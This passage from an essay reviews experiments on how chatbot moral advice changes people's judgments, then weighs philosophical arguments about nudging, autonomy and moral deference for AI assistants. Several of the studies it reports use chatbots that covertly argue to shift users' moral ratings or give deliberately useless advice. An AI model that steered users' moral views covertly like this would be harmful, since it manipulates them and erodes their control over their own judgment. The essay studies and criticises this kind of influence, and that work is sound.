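Someone who approves of pushing the stranger may care a lot about saving five lives, or may simply not mind harming people. To tell these apart, Lyu and colleagues used process dissociation, a method that Conway and Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013. Ten of the dilemmas are incongruent, meaning that a moral rule forbids the harm but causing it leads to better consequences overall. The other ten are congruent, meaning that the harm is similar but does less good, so it is wrong both by the rule and by its consequences, as when someone kills a person to prevent a minor injury.

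The method assumes that a concern for outcomes decides the answer with probability U. If it doesn't, a concern for rules decides it with probability D, and if neither does, the person accepts the harm. In congruent dilemmas both concerns lead to rejection, so people reject harm at a rate of U + (1 − U)·D. In incongruent dilemmas only the concern for rules does, so the rate is (1 − U)·D. Rearranging gives

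U = P(reject harm, congruent) − P(reject harm, incongruent)

D = P(reject harm, incongruent) / (1 − U)

Here is an invented example of one person before and after talking to a chatbot, with two possible outcomes.

| | Harm rejected, congruent | Harm rejected, incongruent | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| After, outcome A | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
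| After, outcome B | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

In both outcomes, the person now accepts seven of the ten sacrifices that have better consequences, up from five. In outcome A this is mainly because they pay more attention to consequences, whereas in outcome B they have become more willing to harm people even for little benefit. Researchers who asked only about the footbridge could not tell these outcomes apart.

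D is undefined when U is 1, so the researchers had to exclude the few people whose answers were perfectly utilitarian. The method also treats every rejection as a moral stance, but Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that some people may reject a sacrifice because they doubt it would work.

#### Right away and two weeks later

In the first study, 124 participants judged the 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with a chatbot a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. The table shows average scores, on the researchers' scale, for the inclination that each chatbot promoted.

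| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | D | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Utilitarian | U | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by d = 0.90 in deontological inclination and by 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73, which is still about as large as the average default effect. Each chatbot raised the inclination it promoted without clearly lowering the other.

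Lyu and colleagues take the lasting difference as a sign that people internalised the arguments, but the participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time. Someone who discussed a dilemma over several messages may remember their decision two weeks later and repeat it without having adopted any general principle. New dilemmas in the final session would have tested this.

Participants also had an unusual amount of exposure, exchanging about 49 messages each with a chatbot that never changed its theory. An ordinary assistant may survey the main views or favour different ones on different questions. The results show the effect of consistent advocacy, and no one should expect a single answer about eating meat to have nearly as large an effect.

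#### Effects on policy

In the second study, Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned 274 Americans to one of the chatbots or to a control group that judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with the control group, people who used the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontological inclination and 0.75 lower on utilitarian inclination. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian inclination by 0.67 standard deviations and had no clear effect on deontological inclination.

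All participants then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, the death penalty and a ban on most private gun ownership. The researchers estimated how far each chatbot changed people's views of a policy through the inclination it promoted. They multiplied the chatbot's effect on that inclination by the strength of the link between the inclination and support for the policy.

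For abortion rights, the deontological chatbot raised the inclination by 0.63 points. Each extra point was associated with about 0.8 points less agreement on a seven-point scale, so the indirect effect was about −0.5. The indirect effect on agreement was also clearly negative for nine other policies, and the indirect effect on willingness to vote for a policy was negative for all 11. The utilitarian chatbot had no clear indirect effect on any of them.

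The direction of these effects is odd if the chatbot taught people a moral theory. People who used the deontological chatbot became less favourable to abortion rights and gun restrictions, as many conservatives are, but also to the death penalty and torturing terrorists. Lyu and colleagues suggest that attachment to rules makes people wary of doing something wrong, and therefore of any change. This would explain the pattern, because they described every policy as new. A more mundane explanation is that reading 20 arguments against doing something got people into the habit of saying no.

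The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, but they could not assign people's inclinations. Religious participants, for instance, might score higher on deontological inclination and also oppose abortion, and the calculation of indirect effects would then attribute some of that opposition to the chatbot. The indirect effects are therefore weaker evidence than the changes in judgments about the dilemmas.

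### Arguing against a first judgment

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, looked at more ordinary wrongdoing, such as a manager who promotes a poorly performing relative. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated eight such cases from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral) and talked to a chatbot for five minutes after each rating. In four cases, the chatbot discussed the case under secret instructions to change the person's rating. In the other four, it chatted about a harmless topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

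As instructed, the chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. These are the average ratings for the 26 people who experienced both kinds of persuasion and completed the follow-up after about two weeks.

| Condition | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
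| Harmless topic | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

This design is vulnerable to regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. A rating of 7.5 partly reflects the person's view and partly reflects chance, such as a careless click or a bad mood. The chance part will probably be smaller next time. The expected second rating is

average + r × (first rating − average)

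where r is the correlation between ratings on the two occasions. If the average is 5.5 and r is 0.8, people who first gave a 7.5 will give 7.1 on average the second time, even if nobody has spoken to them. That is as large as the immediate drop in the table. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, so regression and persuasion would look the same.

Teng and colleagues address regression to the mean by splitting the harmless-topic ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below it. Neither group changed clearly within the five minutes, but the ratings the chatbot tried to change did. This is good evidence that the immediate effect was more than regression.

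The two-week results are less reassuring. Over that period, harmless-topic ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. The researchers see this as proof that the persuasion lasted. But it also means the harmless-topic ratings were moving toward the lowered ones, so part of the difference the chatbot had made was disappearing. Similarly, older employees without automatic enrolment eventually saved more.

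The paper also reports that the effects grew over the two weeks, with Cohen's d rising from 1.58 to 2.27 for strictness and from 0.74 to 1.04 for leniency. But these numbers appear to be the standard deviations of people's changes, not effect sizes. Dividing the average changes by them gives effect sizes that fell from 0.79 to 0.65 for strictness and from 0.54 to 0.51 for leniency. Unlike the printed values, these recalculated ones fit the paper's significance tests. They measure change relative to how much individuals' changes varied, so they aren't directly comparable with the effect sizes for defaults.

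Teng and colleagues infer that people didn't notice the persuasive chatbot's aim, because participants found it about as likable and convincing as the harmless one. This is possible, but people can notice that someone is arguing with them and still like that person. The chatbot also had little consistent effect on a closely related judgment, how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer.

#### Older and younger adults

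In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026), the AI openly disagreed with people. The study had 56 Japanese participants aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83. After they judged the two trolley problems, an experimenter reminded them of their answers and played a video of ChatGPT producing arguments for the opposite side. The participants read the arguments aloud and then judged the problems again. The table shows how many switched sides.

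| Dilemma | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23% | 39% |
| Footbridge | 32% | 41% |

The difference between age groups in how many people switched sides was not quite statistically significant. Older adults changed their ratings significantly more on the switch dilemma, but not on the footbridge dilemma. Among older adults, those who switched sides on the footbridge dilemma had lower scores on most of the cognitive tests.

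Unfamiliarity with the technology could also explain the difference between the age groups, since only 12% of the older participants had ever used a language model, compared with 84% of the younger ones. Tamura and colleagues also had no comparison group that judged again without reading a counterargument. Some people near the middle of the scale would have crossed the midpoint anyway, and others may have felt that the experimenter expected them to reconsider. The figures are therefore upper estimates of the effect of these arguments, although a longer conversation might have had a larger effect.

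#### Advice that pulls back

Even when advice still influences people after two weeks without further input, an opposing opinion may undo its effect. *Robots in the moral loop* describes a field study in which military cadets made a moral decision, received advice from a robot or a human, and then received the opposite advice. About half of them moved towards the first recommendation, which favoured the greatest overall benefit. Most of those moved again after the second, often back to their original position. The study concludes that isolated recommendations are unlikely to change people's moral priorities permanently.

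This suggests that how long an effect lasts depends partly on what people hear next. It doesn't contradict Lyu and colleagues, whose participants heard one theory 20 times and no organised reply to it. Someone who reads an assistant's verdict on eating meat, by contrast, may hear a friend disagree over dinner that evening.

### Everyday dilemmas

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used moral problems that a user might really have, rather than dilemmas few people ask an assistant about, such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In one problem, a person has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would sell for $300 online.

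In the first study, 189 people in Britain read six moral dilemmas, each with a selfish and an altruistic option. Each dilemma came with four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o in favor of one option. The researchers attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a doctorate. Participants then marked on a 100-point scale what the person in the dilemma should do. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable but followed both advisers equally.

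The average combines mixed results. Among people who thought the advice came from ChatGPT, it had a clear effect on only three of the six dilemmas. The standard deviation of answers was about 32 points in the researchers' third study. If it was similar here, the 13-point difference between opposite pieces of advice was about 0.4 standard deviations, less than half the size of ChatGPT's effect on the footbridge dilemma.

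#### A bad adviser

In the second study, 490 people first judged either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car. They then asked their own questions to a chatbot called AdviceAI (actually GPT-4o). In half of the conditions, the researchers told it to give useless advice that looked useful. When one participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, AdviceAI recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants.

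AdviceAI then gave the same advice on the first dilemma as in the earlier study. People who had seen it give nonsensical answers trusted it much less, but its advice changed their judgments about as much as everyone else's. Selfish advice moved answers by about 18 points. Altruistic advice moved them by about 6 points when AdviceAI had been useful and about 11 when it had been useless, a difference that chance could explain. These shifts are probably larger than usual, because the researchers chose two dilemmas on which advice had already shifted people's judgments.

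#### Good reasons, no reasons and bad reasons

The third study tested whether the reasons given for the advice mattered. All 663 participants received selfish advice from AdviceAI. One group read sensible reasons, for example that the extra $100 could pay for future upgrades. A second group read the recommendation without reasons, plus a neutral summary of the dilemma to make the text equally long. A third group read absurd reasons, for example that laptops become sentient and feel unappreciated if they sell for too little.

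The recommendation alone made people's answers about 7 points more selfish than before. Adding sensible reasons had no clear further effect. Absurd reasons instead made answers about 7 points more altruistic. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it, without working out whether the reasons are right.

The finding that reasons add nothing is more credible now that it comes from both a trolley problem and everyday dilemmas. But the sensible reasons in this study were weak. People already know that $300 is more than $200, and in the first study participants rated the quality of the selfish advice at only 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice. An argument someone has never considered, such as evidence about how pigs experience pain, could have an effect that these experiments would not detect.

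Seven points is about 0.2 standard deviations. The estimate based on defaults was a difference of 0.2 between people who read opposite verdicts, or about 0.1 between people who read either verdict and people who read none. That estimate looks somewhat low, at least for judgments given right after reading the advice, on questions where advice has an effect. The footbridge results suggest a much larger effect than the estimate, and Ikeda's null result suggests a smaller one.

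Even in Landes and colleagues' studies, the researchers told the AI which option to defend. Among the experiments described here, only Krügel and colleagues' used verdicts that an assistant reached without being told which side to take, and those verdicts date from 2022. A current assistant that often answers with a survey of views could influence users' conclusions much less.

### Who changes their mind

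The experiments on moral advice mostly fail to show that people who trust an adviser more follow its advice more. We would expect that pattern if people followed advice because they took it as an endorsement. Trust in AI did not predict who changed their answer in Ikeda's study or in Tamura and colleagues', and AdviceAI's record made no difference in Landes and colleagues'. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) summarises research with 6,896 people in 12 countries, who trusted human advisers more than AI but still tended to adjust their judgments towards the AI's advice.

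How sure people are of their own judgment does seem to matter. In Tamura and colleagues' study, people who had found a dilemma difficult were more likely to change their answer to it. On the switch dilemma, people with little confidence in their first answer were also more likely to change it. Ikeda found more influence on people who generally worry about making wrong decisions. These findings fit the expectation that undecided people are the easiest to steer, but they count against the idea that such people also have to trust the assistant, so someone who distrusts AI and has no idea what to do may still take its advice.

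People may judge moral advice by its content and pay little attention to whether it came from an AI or a person. In four studies for a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff found that AI and human advisers were about equally persuasive. People's judgments depended more on whether the advice seemed useful and fitted their moral outlook.

### From one reader to millions

If a chatbot is only about as persuasive as a human adviser, its effect on public opinion depends on how many people it advises and whether it gives them all the same advice. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The net number of people who end up on one side because of an assistant is

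N × v × (q − (1 − q)) × s × k

N is the number of people who ask the question, v is the share of replies that give a verdict, and q is the share of those verdicts that favour the more common side. Among people who read a verdict, s is the shift compared with reading nothing, and k is the part of that shift that lasts. The term in brackets accounts for opposite verdicts cancelling out.

Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of them, or 9 million people, ask whether eating meat is wrong. Suppose also that a verdict shifts agreement by five percentage points, the estimate based on defaults, and that two thirds of the shift lasts, roughly what Lyu and colleagues found after two weeks. The result then depends on what the assistant says.

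| | Same verdict every time | Occasional, mixed verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| People who ask (N) | 9 million | 9 million |
| Replies with a verdict (v) | 100% | 20% |
| Verdicts on the more common side (q) | 100% | 75% |
| Shift among readers (s) | 5 points | 5 points |
| Part that lasts (k) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Net number of people moved | 300,000 | 30,000 |

Now suppose that the same 9 million people each ask a different friend, and that the friends are just as persuasive and equally likely to take either side. As many individuals change their minds as in the first column, but nearly all the changes cancel out, typically leaving a net effect of about 100 people. If the ChatGPT of 2022 had argued for each side equally often, it too could have influenced a great many users without moving public opinion.

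The calculation treats all users alike, whatever they thought beforehand. It ignores that people may pass the verdict on to others, which would increase the effect, or hear objections from them, which would reduce it. The figure for k comes from an unusually intensive experiment and covers only two weeks. These experiments measured judgments and intentions, so the 300,000 people may not eat any differently.

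Even the larger number is 0.03% of ChatGPT's weekly users, far too small a change for an opinion poll to detect. With the same s and k, an assistant that always gave the same verdict would have to reach 30% of a population to move the population's opinion by one percentage point.

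## When it is permissible to steer people's moral views

Most of the arguments about whether a company may steer so many people's moral views come from a debate over pensions and cafeterias, where nearly everyone agrees on what a good outcome is. Several of these arguments are weaker when applied to contested moral questions, because people disagree about what a good outcome is.

### Whether steering is inevitable

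The best-known defence of nudging is that nobody can avoid it. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) describes a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could arrange the food to make customers best off, at random, to make them as obese as possible, or to try to give them what they would choose on their own. Sunstein and Thaler think nobody would defend arranging it at random or to make customers obese. Giving customers what they would choose on their own is often impossible, although it sounds more respectful, because what they choose depends on the arrangement. The remaining option is to arrange the food to make customers best off.

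The same reasoning applies to an assistant up to a point. Any first reply to "Is it wrong to eat meat?", even a refusal, may have some influence, so it makes little sense to blame a company merely for having an influence. But the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't favour any direction. The director has to arrange the food somehow, but to conclude that the fruit should go first, she must also assume that fruit is better for her customers than cake. Most readers make that assumption without noticing. The equivalent assumption for meat is that one of the answers is right, which is what people disagree about. Sunstein and Thaler say in a footnote that they don't want to take sides in reasonable disputes about welfare, and one of their examples is whether abortion is a good choice for young, unmarried women.

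Without an agreed premise, the random policy looks better than it did in the cafeteria example. An assistant that surveys the arguments has to put one side first, and if nobody is entitled to say which side should get that advantage, a random draw is a fair way to choose. Random verdicts are harder to defend because, although they would roughly cancel out across the population, each user would get an answer that nobody had any reason to believe.

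The fact that some influence is inevitable also doesn't make any particular amount of it inevitable. *Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003) itself draws this distinction. Somebody has to decide whether fruit or dessert comes first in the line. Moving the desserts to another part of the room, so that diners must get up again to get one, goes beyond what is inevitable, and Thaler and Sunstein defend it separately by arguing that some diners want help resisting temptation. Giving a verdict on eating meat is like moving the desserts, because the company could have its assistant set out the main views and stop there. The company therefore needs a reason for going further.

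Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, objects to the premise that choice architecture is everywhere. Many old cities grew without a planner, and he sees little point in calling their growth "urban planning". One could just as well call the Amazon rainforest "garden architecture" and conclude that garden architecture is inevitable. He thinks a person who designs an influence has to justify it, even though undesigned influences surround us.

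That distinction excuses AI companies less than it might seem to. Some models tend to answer "no" however the question is phrased, and nobody planned this. But once researchers have measured such a tendency and the company knows about it, a company that leaves it in place is choosing to do so.

### Better off by whose standards

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein choose which way to steer people by asking what would make them better off "as judged by themselves". This standard is meant to stop planners from imposing their own values, and it mostly does so for pensions.

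Suppose Maria has never thought much about whether eating meat is wrong. An assistant tells her that it is, she comes to agree, and a year later she is glad somebody told her. Now suppose instead that it tells her eating meat is fine, she carries on, and a year later she is glad she didn't worry about it. Either answer made her better off by the standards she ends up with, so we can't use those standards to decide which one the assistant should have given. Her earlier standards don't help either, because she had no view.

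The test still works when people already hold the relevant principle, but it runs into problems when the assistant supplies the principle. If Maria thinks it's wrong to cause animals serious pain for little benefit, but doesn't know how farms keep pigs, a description of the farms helps her apply that principle, and she can judge whether it did.

Hausman, in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, finds a difficulty, even in ordinary cases, with Thaler and Sunstein's standard for a correct choice. Their standard is people's "purified" preferences, roughly those they would have with full information and no failures of reasoning or willpower. But behavioural economics, the research that inspired nudging, has found that people don't have a stable ranking of the alternatives. A committed vegetarian probably does have a stable preference about eating meat, but undecided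 people are less likely to, and an assistant's verdict seems to influence them most.

When planners can't measure welfare directly, Thaler and Sunstein suggest three substitutes. None of them transfers well:

- Planners can pick what the majority would choose if it had to say. An assistant that did this would tell people what most people already think. That is reasonable evidence of what employees want from a pension and poor evidence of what is right, since majorities have accepted slavery. Thaler and Sunstein also warn of circularity, because the majority's choice may itself come from an earlier default.
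- They can make people choose explicitly. An assistant could ask for the user's own view first, which avoids picking a side, though the view may be badly informed. Sunstein and Thaler also count this as a kind of paternalism towards people who would rather not choose.
- They can pick the default that the fewest people reject. For a moral verdict, silence might mean agreement, but it might also mean that the user lost interest or never thought of arguing.

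Using the chooser's welfare has a further problem, because most people who think eating meat is wrong object mainly for the animals' sake. Sunstein and Thaler use a separate term, libertarian benevolence, for defaults that serve others. Their example is presumed consent to organ donation, which they favour at first glance because it should save many lives without compromising any other important value. That reasoning depends on agreement about who the others are and how much they count. But people who disagree about abortion disagree partly about whether there is a second person with a claim to protection, and people who disagree about meat often disagree about how much an animal's interests weigh. Setting a default for the sake of these third parties therefore takes a side in the moral disagreement.

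### Control over one's own judgment

The main objection to nudging is that it can reduce people's autonomy. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch made this objection in a 2010 essay, which *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) quotes at length. Hausman and Welch distinguish freedom, the alternatives a person has, from autonomy, the control a person has over their own evaluations and deliberation. A default barely affects freedom. But if it influences people by means other than rational persuasion, their actions reflect the tactics of whoever set it as well as their own assessment.

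Hausman and Welch think this can be worse than open constraint. A driver who wears a seat belt to avoid a fine still chooses, though from a limited set of options. Someone who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message on television has lost some control over his deliberation. Gingerich (2015) quotes their conclusion that, on the face of it, attempts to undermine such control threaten liberty as much as overt coercion does. He also cites the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who finds "an element of insult" in Sunstein's enthusiasm for nudges.

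I think the objection is stronger for moral views than for lunch choices. A student who takes the salad because it came first can still decide later that she dislikes salad. If she picks up a moral view the same way, she may then use it to judge other influences on her, including the assistant's next answer.

Sunstein argues in *The Ethics of Nudging* that autonomy often calls for nudges, partly because they let people give their limited time and attention to what matters most to them. This is convincing for pension forms but less so for moral questions, which many people would count among the things that matter most. Still, someone with a minor moral question, such as one about selling a laptop to an uncle, may reasonably want a quick answer and more time for other things.

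Hausman and Welch also accept some nudges. They allow shaping that is unavoidable, and they do not object to measures such as cooling-off periods, which counteract a weakness in people's reasoning without favouring any option. An assistant's suggestion to sleep on a decision, or to look at the strongest opposing argument, would be a similar measure.

#### Seeing the influence

Some defenders of nudging hold that an influence is acceptable if people can see it. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, asks for transparency about each token, meaning each single use of the technique. If a government announced that it would use subliminal images to fight obesity, the public would know the type of influence, but nobody could notice a particular image. In a cafeteria that puts carrots in front to encourage people to eat them, a watchful customer can notice the placement. Bovens asks for this transparency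 only in principle, because nudges "work best in the dark" and a large sign beside the carrots might spoil the effect.

A plain verdict passes this test easily, because the user can read that the assistant thinks eating meat is wrong. A slanted survey does worse, because a user will notice a missing objection only if she already knows about it. The pull towards "no" is even harder to see in a single conversation. A suspicious user could ask the same question both ways, which may satisfy Bovens's "in principle" standard, but researchers needed many thousands of trials to measure the pattern properly. For most users, these influences are closer to the subliminal image than to the carrots. In this respect, an openly stated opinion is less objectionable than a survey that only looks neutral.

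#### Resisting it

Saghai (2013) argues in *Salvaging the concept of nudge* that an influence preserves freedom of choice only if people can easily resist it. They must be able to notice the pressure and hold back the response it triggers, and their circumstances must not make either hard. Time pressure, fatigue, distraction and submission to a perceived authority can all make resistance harder. If an influence leaves the options open but people can't easily resist it, Saghai calls it a behavioural prod instead of a nudge. One of his examples is a drug advertisement that lists side effects in a monotone over pictures of butterflies.

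An assistant that users regard as an authority might therefore be a prod, although most of the experiments on moral advice did not find that people who trusted the adviser more followed its advice more.

Saghai's account is harder to apply to people who have no view. An influence is easily resistible when a person could effortlessly oppose it *if she did not want to go along*. Someone who is indifferent has no such wish, so Saghai says the criterion doesn't apply to her. He calls this case shaping from scratch and places it somewhere between controlling and non-controlling influence. He doesn't conclude that it is always wrong. But his account implies that the usual reassurance, that users are free to disagree, means less for the undecided than for vegetarians and cattle farmers, who are hard to sway anyway.

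Here is how his categories would apply to an assistant's answer about meat.

| What happens | Category |
|---|---|
| A reader weighs the reasons for a verdict and accepts them | Rational persuasion |
| A reader leans the other way, goes along with a confident verdict, and could easily have kept her own view | Nudge |
| A reader with no view adopts the verdict because she met it first | Shaping from scratch |
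| A survey hides the main objections from a reader who trusts it to be complete | Behavioural prod |

Saghai wants more protection for some decisions than easy resistibility provides. He argues that certain choices, such as end-of-life and reproductive ones, matter so much to leading a self-determined life that others should control them as little as possible. Assisted dying and abortion, two of the most contested moral questions, concern such choices.

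#### Whether giving reasons is enough

If nudges are objectionable because they bypass reasoning, an obvious remedy is to give reasons. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine calls offering arguments the most respectful way to address people, because it engages their capacity for reflection. An assistant usually gives arguments with its verdict, so perhaps it is persuading users rather than nudging them, and the objection doesn't apply.

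Whether an assistant's answer counts as persuasion or a nudge depends on whether one looks at the aim or the effect. Hausman and Welch admit that an attempt at rational persuasion may succeed because of a soft smile or an aura of authority, but they think it still differs greatly in aim and attitude from exploiting somebody's inattention. By that standard, a developer who trains an assistant to give honest reasons is persuading users. But if a nudge is an influence that works by something other than the reasons given, much of the answer's effect may be a nudge, since advice without reasons moved people about as far as advice with reasons in the experiments.

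The developer's aim matters more than the effect on users for deciding whether to blame the developer, but less for deciding what has happened to the user. A developer who knows that the assistant's reasons account for little of the change in users' views can't keep citing good intentions as a defence. Honest reasons can also steer users when the selection is one-sided. Someone who reads three sound arguments against eating meat and none in favour may assess each one carefully and still misjudge the overall balance of arguments.

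### Taking a moral view on trust

Some people want a verdict on a moral question and are content to defer to someone else's judgment. Such moral deference need not involve anything hidden or manipulative, and philosophers disagree about whether anything is wrong with it.

Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), gives the example of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat and has recently realised that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. The friend is reliable, so Eleanor believes it. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but denies that she understands why. To understand, in Hills's sense, Eleanor would have to be able to explain the reasons in her own words, draw the conclusion from them herself, and reach the right conclusion in a similar case where the details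 differ. If someone offers her a leather coat or an egg from a neighbour's hen, she will have to ask her friend again. Hills also thinks a person who lacks this understanding can do the right thing without doing it for the right reasons.

Sarah McGrath, in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), asks why it seems odd to defer on a purely moral question when we readily defer on so many others. If there are moral facts, someone could know them better than we do, and asking that person should be as sensible as asking for directions. One relevant difference, which she points out in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008), is that we can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather but have no comparable independent check on who is good at moral judgment.

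David Enoch disagrees in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). He accepts that understanding is valuable, but thinks it can matter less than not wronging people. Suppose I must make a decision that affects others, and I get such decisions right 70% of the time while my adviser gets them right 85% of the time. My risk of wronging somebody is 30% if I follow my own judgment and 15% if I defer. If I insisted on my own judgment, I would be making other people bear twice the risk for the sake of my moral development.

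Enoch's argument depends on knowing that the adviser is better. Suppose I think an assistant is equally likely to be right 85% of the time or 50% of the time. Its expected accuracy is then (85 + 50) / 2, or 67.5%, which is slightly lower than mine. Researchers can at least check whether a model gives the same advice when a question is reworded, but a model that passes could still be consistently wrong.

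In *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012), Paulina Sliwa observes that people often ask friends for moral advice, such as when they suspect self-interest is clouding their judgment, and that nobody finds this strange. She argues that when deference looks bad, something other than the deference explains it. That seems right about everyday dilemmas such as the uncle and the laptop, and I see little wrong with asking an assistant about those. On a contested question, though, disagreement among informed people is a reason to doubt that any single adviser is reliable enough to defer to.

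Enoch and Sliwa defend the person who decides to defer on moral questions, but it doesn't follow that an assistant should volunteer a verdict to someone who only wanted to know the arguments.

### Nudging people towards true beliefs

A separate debate concerns influences meant to improve people's beliefs. In *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013), Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defends interfering with people's inquiries, without consulting them, to make them better informed. Courts do this when they keep evidence about a defendant's character from jurors who would give it too much weight. He sets two conditions. The interference must not conflict with our other reasons, such as moral ones, and the available evidence must make it highly likely that the interference will improve the beliefs of everyone affected.

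Thomas Grundmann argues in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging* (2021) that a nudged belief can even be knowledge. On such a view, whether a belief is knowledge depends on whether it was formed in a way that reliably leads to the truth. If a person ignores good evidence, but a well-designed presentation reliably gets her to believe what the evidence supports, she may come to know it without weighing the evidence herself.

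Both arguments are strongest on the factual parts of moral questions. An assistant might start with the best evidence on how pigs experience pain because readers would otherwise skip it, and researchers could test whether readers then held more accurate beliefs. For the moral conclusion, nobody can meet Ahlstrom-Vij's second condition in a way both sides would accept, because they disagree about which beliefs would be an improvement. If Grundmann is right and the assistant happens to be reliable about ethics, its users would be in Eleanor's position, with knowledge but without understanding.

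### Two proposals for assistants

#### Defaults that favour moral caution

Some advocates want assistants to lean towards moral caution, especially about animals and the environment. For example, if a user asks for a quick dinner idea without mentioning diet, the assistant would suggest a lentil curry before garlic prawns, briefly explain why, and offer the prawn dish to anyone who wants it.

The case for this begins with the inevitability argument, which works well here. The assistant has to suggest some dish, and no dish is neutral. Even suggesting the most common one has moral consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Advocates then add an argument from uncertainty. Suppose a person thinks there is a one-in-five chance that eating meat seriously wrongs animals. She rates that wrong at 50 units and the loss from a less enjoyable dinner at 2. The expected harm of eating the meat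 is 0.2 × 50, or 10 units, which is more than 2, so the curry is the cautious choice even though she thinks meat is probably fine. Opting out is easy, and the evidence Faunalytics describes suggests that such defaults work.

The strongest objection is that an appeal to caution can support either side. Someone who gives a one-in-five chance to the view that a fetus has a right to life could use the same arithmetic to argue that assistants should discourage abortion. Someone else could assign a large harm to pressing a woman to continue a pregnancy and reach the opposite conclusion. The result depends on the probabilities and weights, and people with different moral views will choose different ones.

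Advocates could take the numbers from experts, so that the assistant answers confidently where a large majority of ethicists agree and hedges where a smaller majority does. In a survey of American professors by Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Sixty percent is far from a consensus, and McGrath's point about independent checks applies to ethicists too.

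A dinner suggestion also differs from a verdict because it influences what users do without changing their opinions, at least at first. Bovens notes that repeated nudges can change people's wider preferences, through habit or because they start to see themselves as the kind of person who eats this way. He is more comfortable with this when the change fits what people already wanted. I think a cautious default for recipes is defensible if the assistant states the reason and remembers when a user opts out. Applying the same default to the question "Is it wrong to eat meat?" would amount to taking a side.

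#### An assistant that asks questions

Koralus prefers assistants that help people inquire. His model is the philosophy tutor, who makes sure students know the main views and face the central questions but doesn't try to win them over. The goal is what he calls erotetic equilibrium ("erotetic" means "to do with questions"). A judgment is in equilibrium if the person would still hold it after considering an appropriate range of further questions.

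Koralus illustrates the idea with a food delivery app. In a hurry, he orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, as he would after long reflection. If the app first shows him a large notice of what is most popular today, he may order that instead, out of a fear of missing out that a minute's thought would dispel. The notice has then moved him away from equilibrium, whereas a good question moves a person toward it. For example, someone who believes that knowledge is justified true belief may give up that theory when asked about a person who looks at a stopped watch that happens to show the right time. Koralus holds that this change of mind is still the person's own, even though the question came from outside.

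This proposal suits contested questions well because the assistant doesn't need to know the right answer or bring users to the same one. A tutor and a student can both reason well and still disagree at the end. Koralus also argues that science and markets correct their mistakes because many people try different things and learn from the results. If everyone in a society consults systems with the same built-in model of what is good, fewer people get the chance to discover that the model is wrong.

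The most serious difficulty is that whoever chooses the questions can steer users' views. An assistant that asks what a pig feels on the way to slaughter will tend to lead users to a different conclusion from one that asks what would become of farming families. Koralus concedes that a tutor's own view guides which questions come up, and that a sophist can superficially resemble a philosopher. He answers that the system must itself seek the truth, and that communities of inquirers should develop the sets of questions it draws on. But users can't easily check whether a system seeks the truth. Koralus says that a novice may have no idea what the tutor thinks, which he regards as a sign of good teaching. By Bovens's test this is a weakness, because a slanted series of questions is harder to notice than an openly stated verdict.

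A person can also reach equilibrium and still be wrong. Someone with a cruel but consistent outlook could answer every question without changing their views. Some users who came for an answer will find the questions a burden. Experiments can test whether Socratic assistants leave people's judgments more their own.

### Who may set a default for so many people

Bovens thinks it matters a great deal who does the nudging. He has little objection when people nudge themselves, for example by rearranging their own fridge, or knowingly choose a partner or an employer who will nudge them. He is more troubled when an elected government does it with majority support, because a minority may not want the state to interfere with how they form their preferences. Schmidt's *Power to Nudge* sets out a related objection, that nudges give governments uncontrolled power over citizens because they are too inconspicuous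 for individuals or democratic institutions to control properly.

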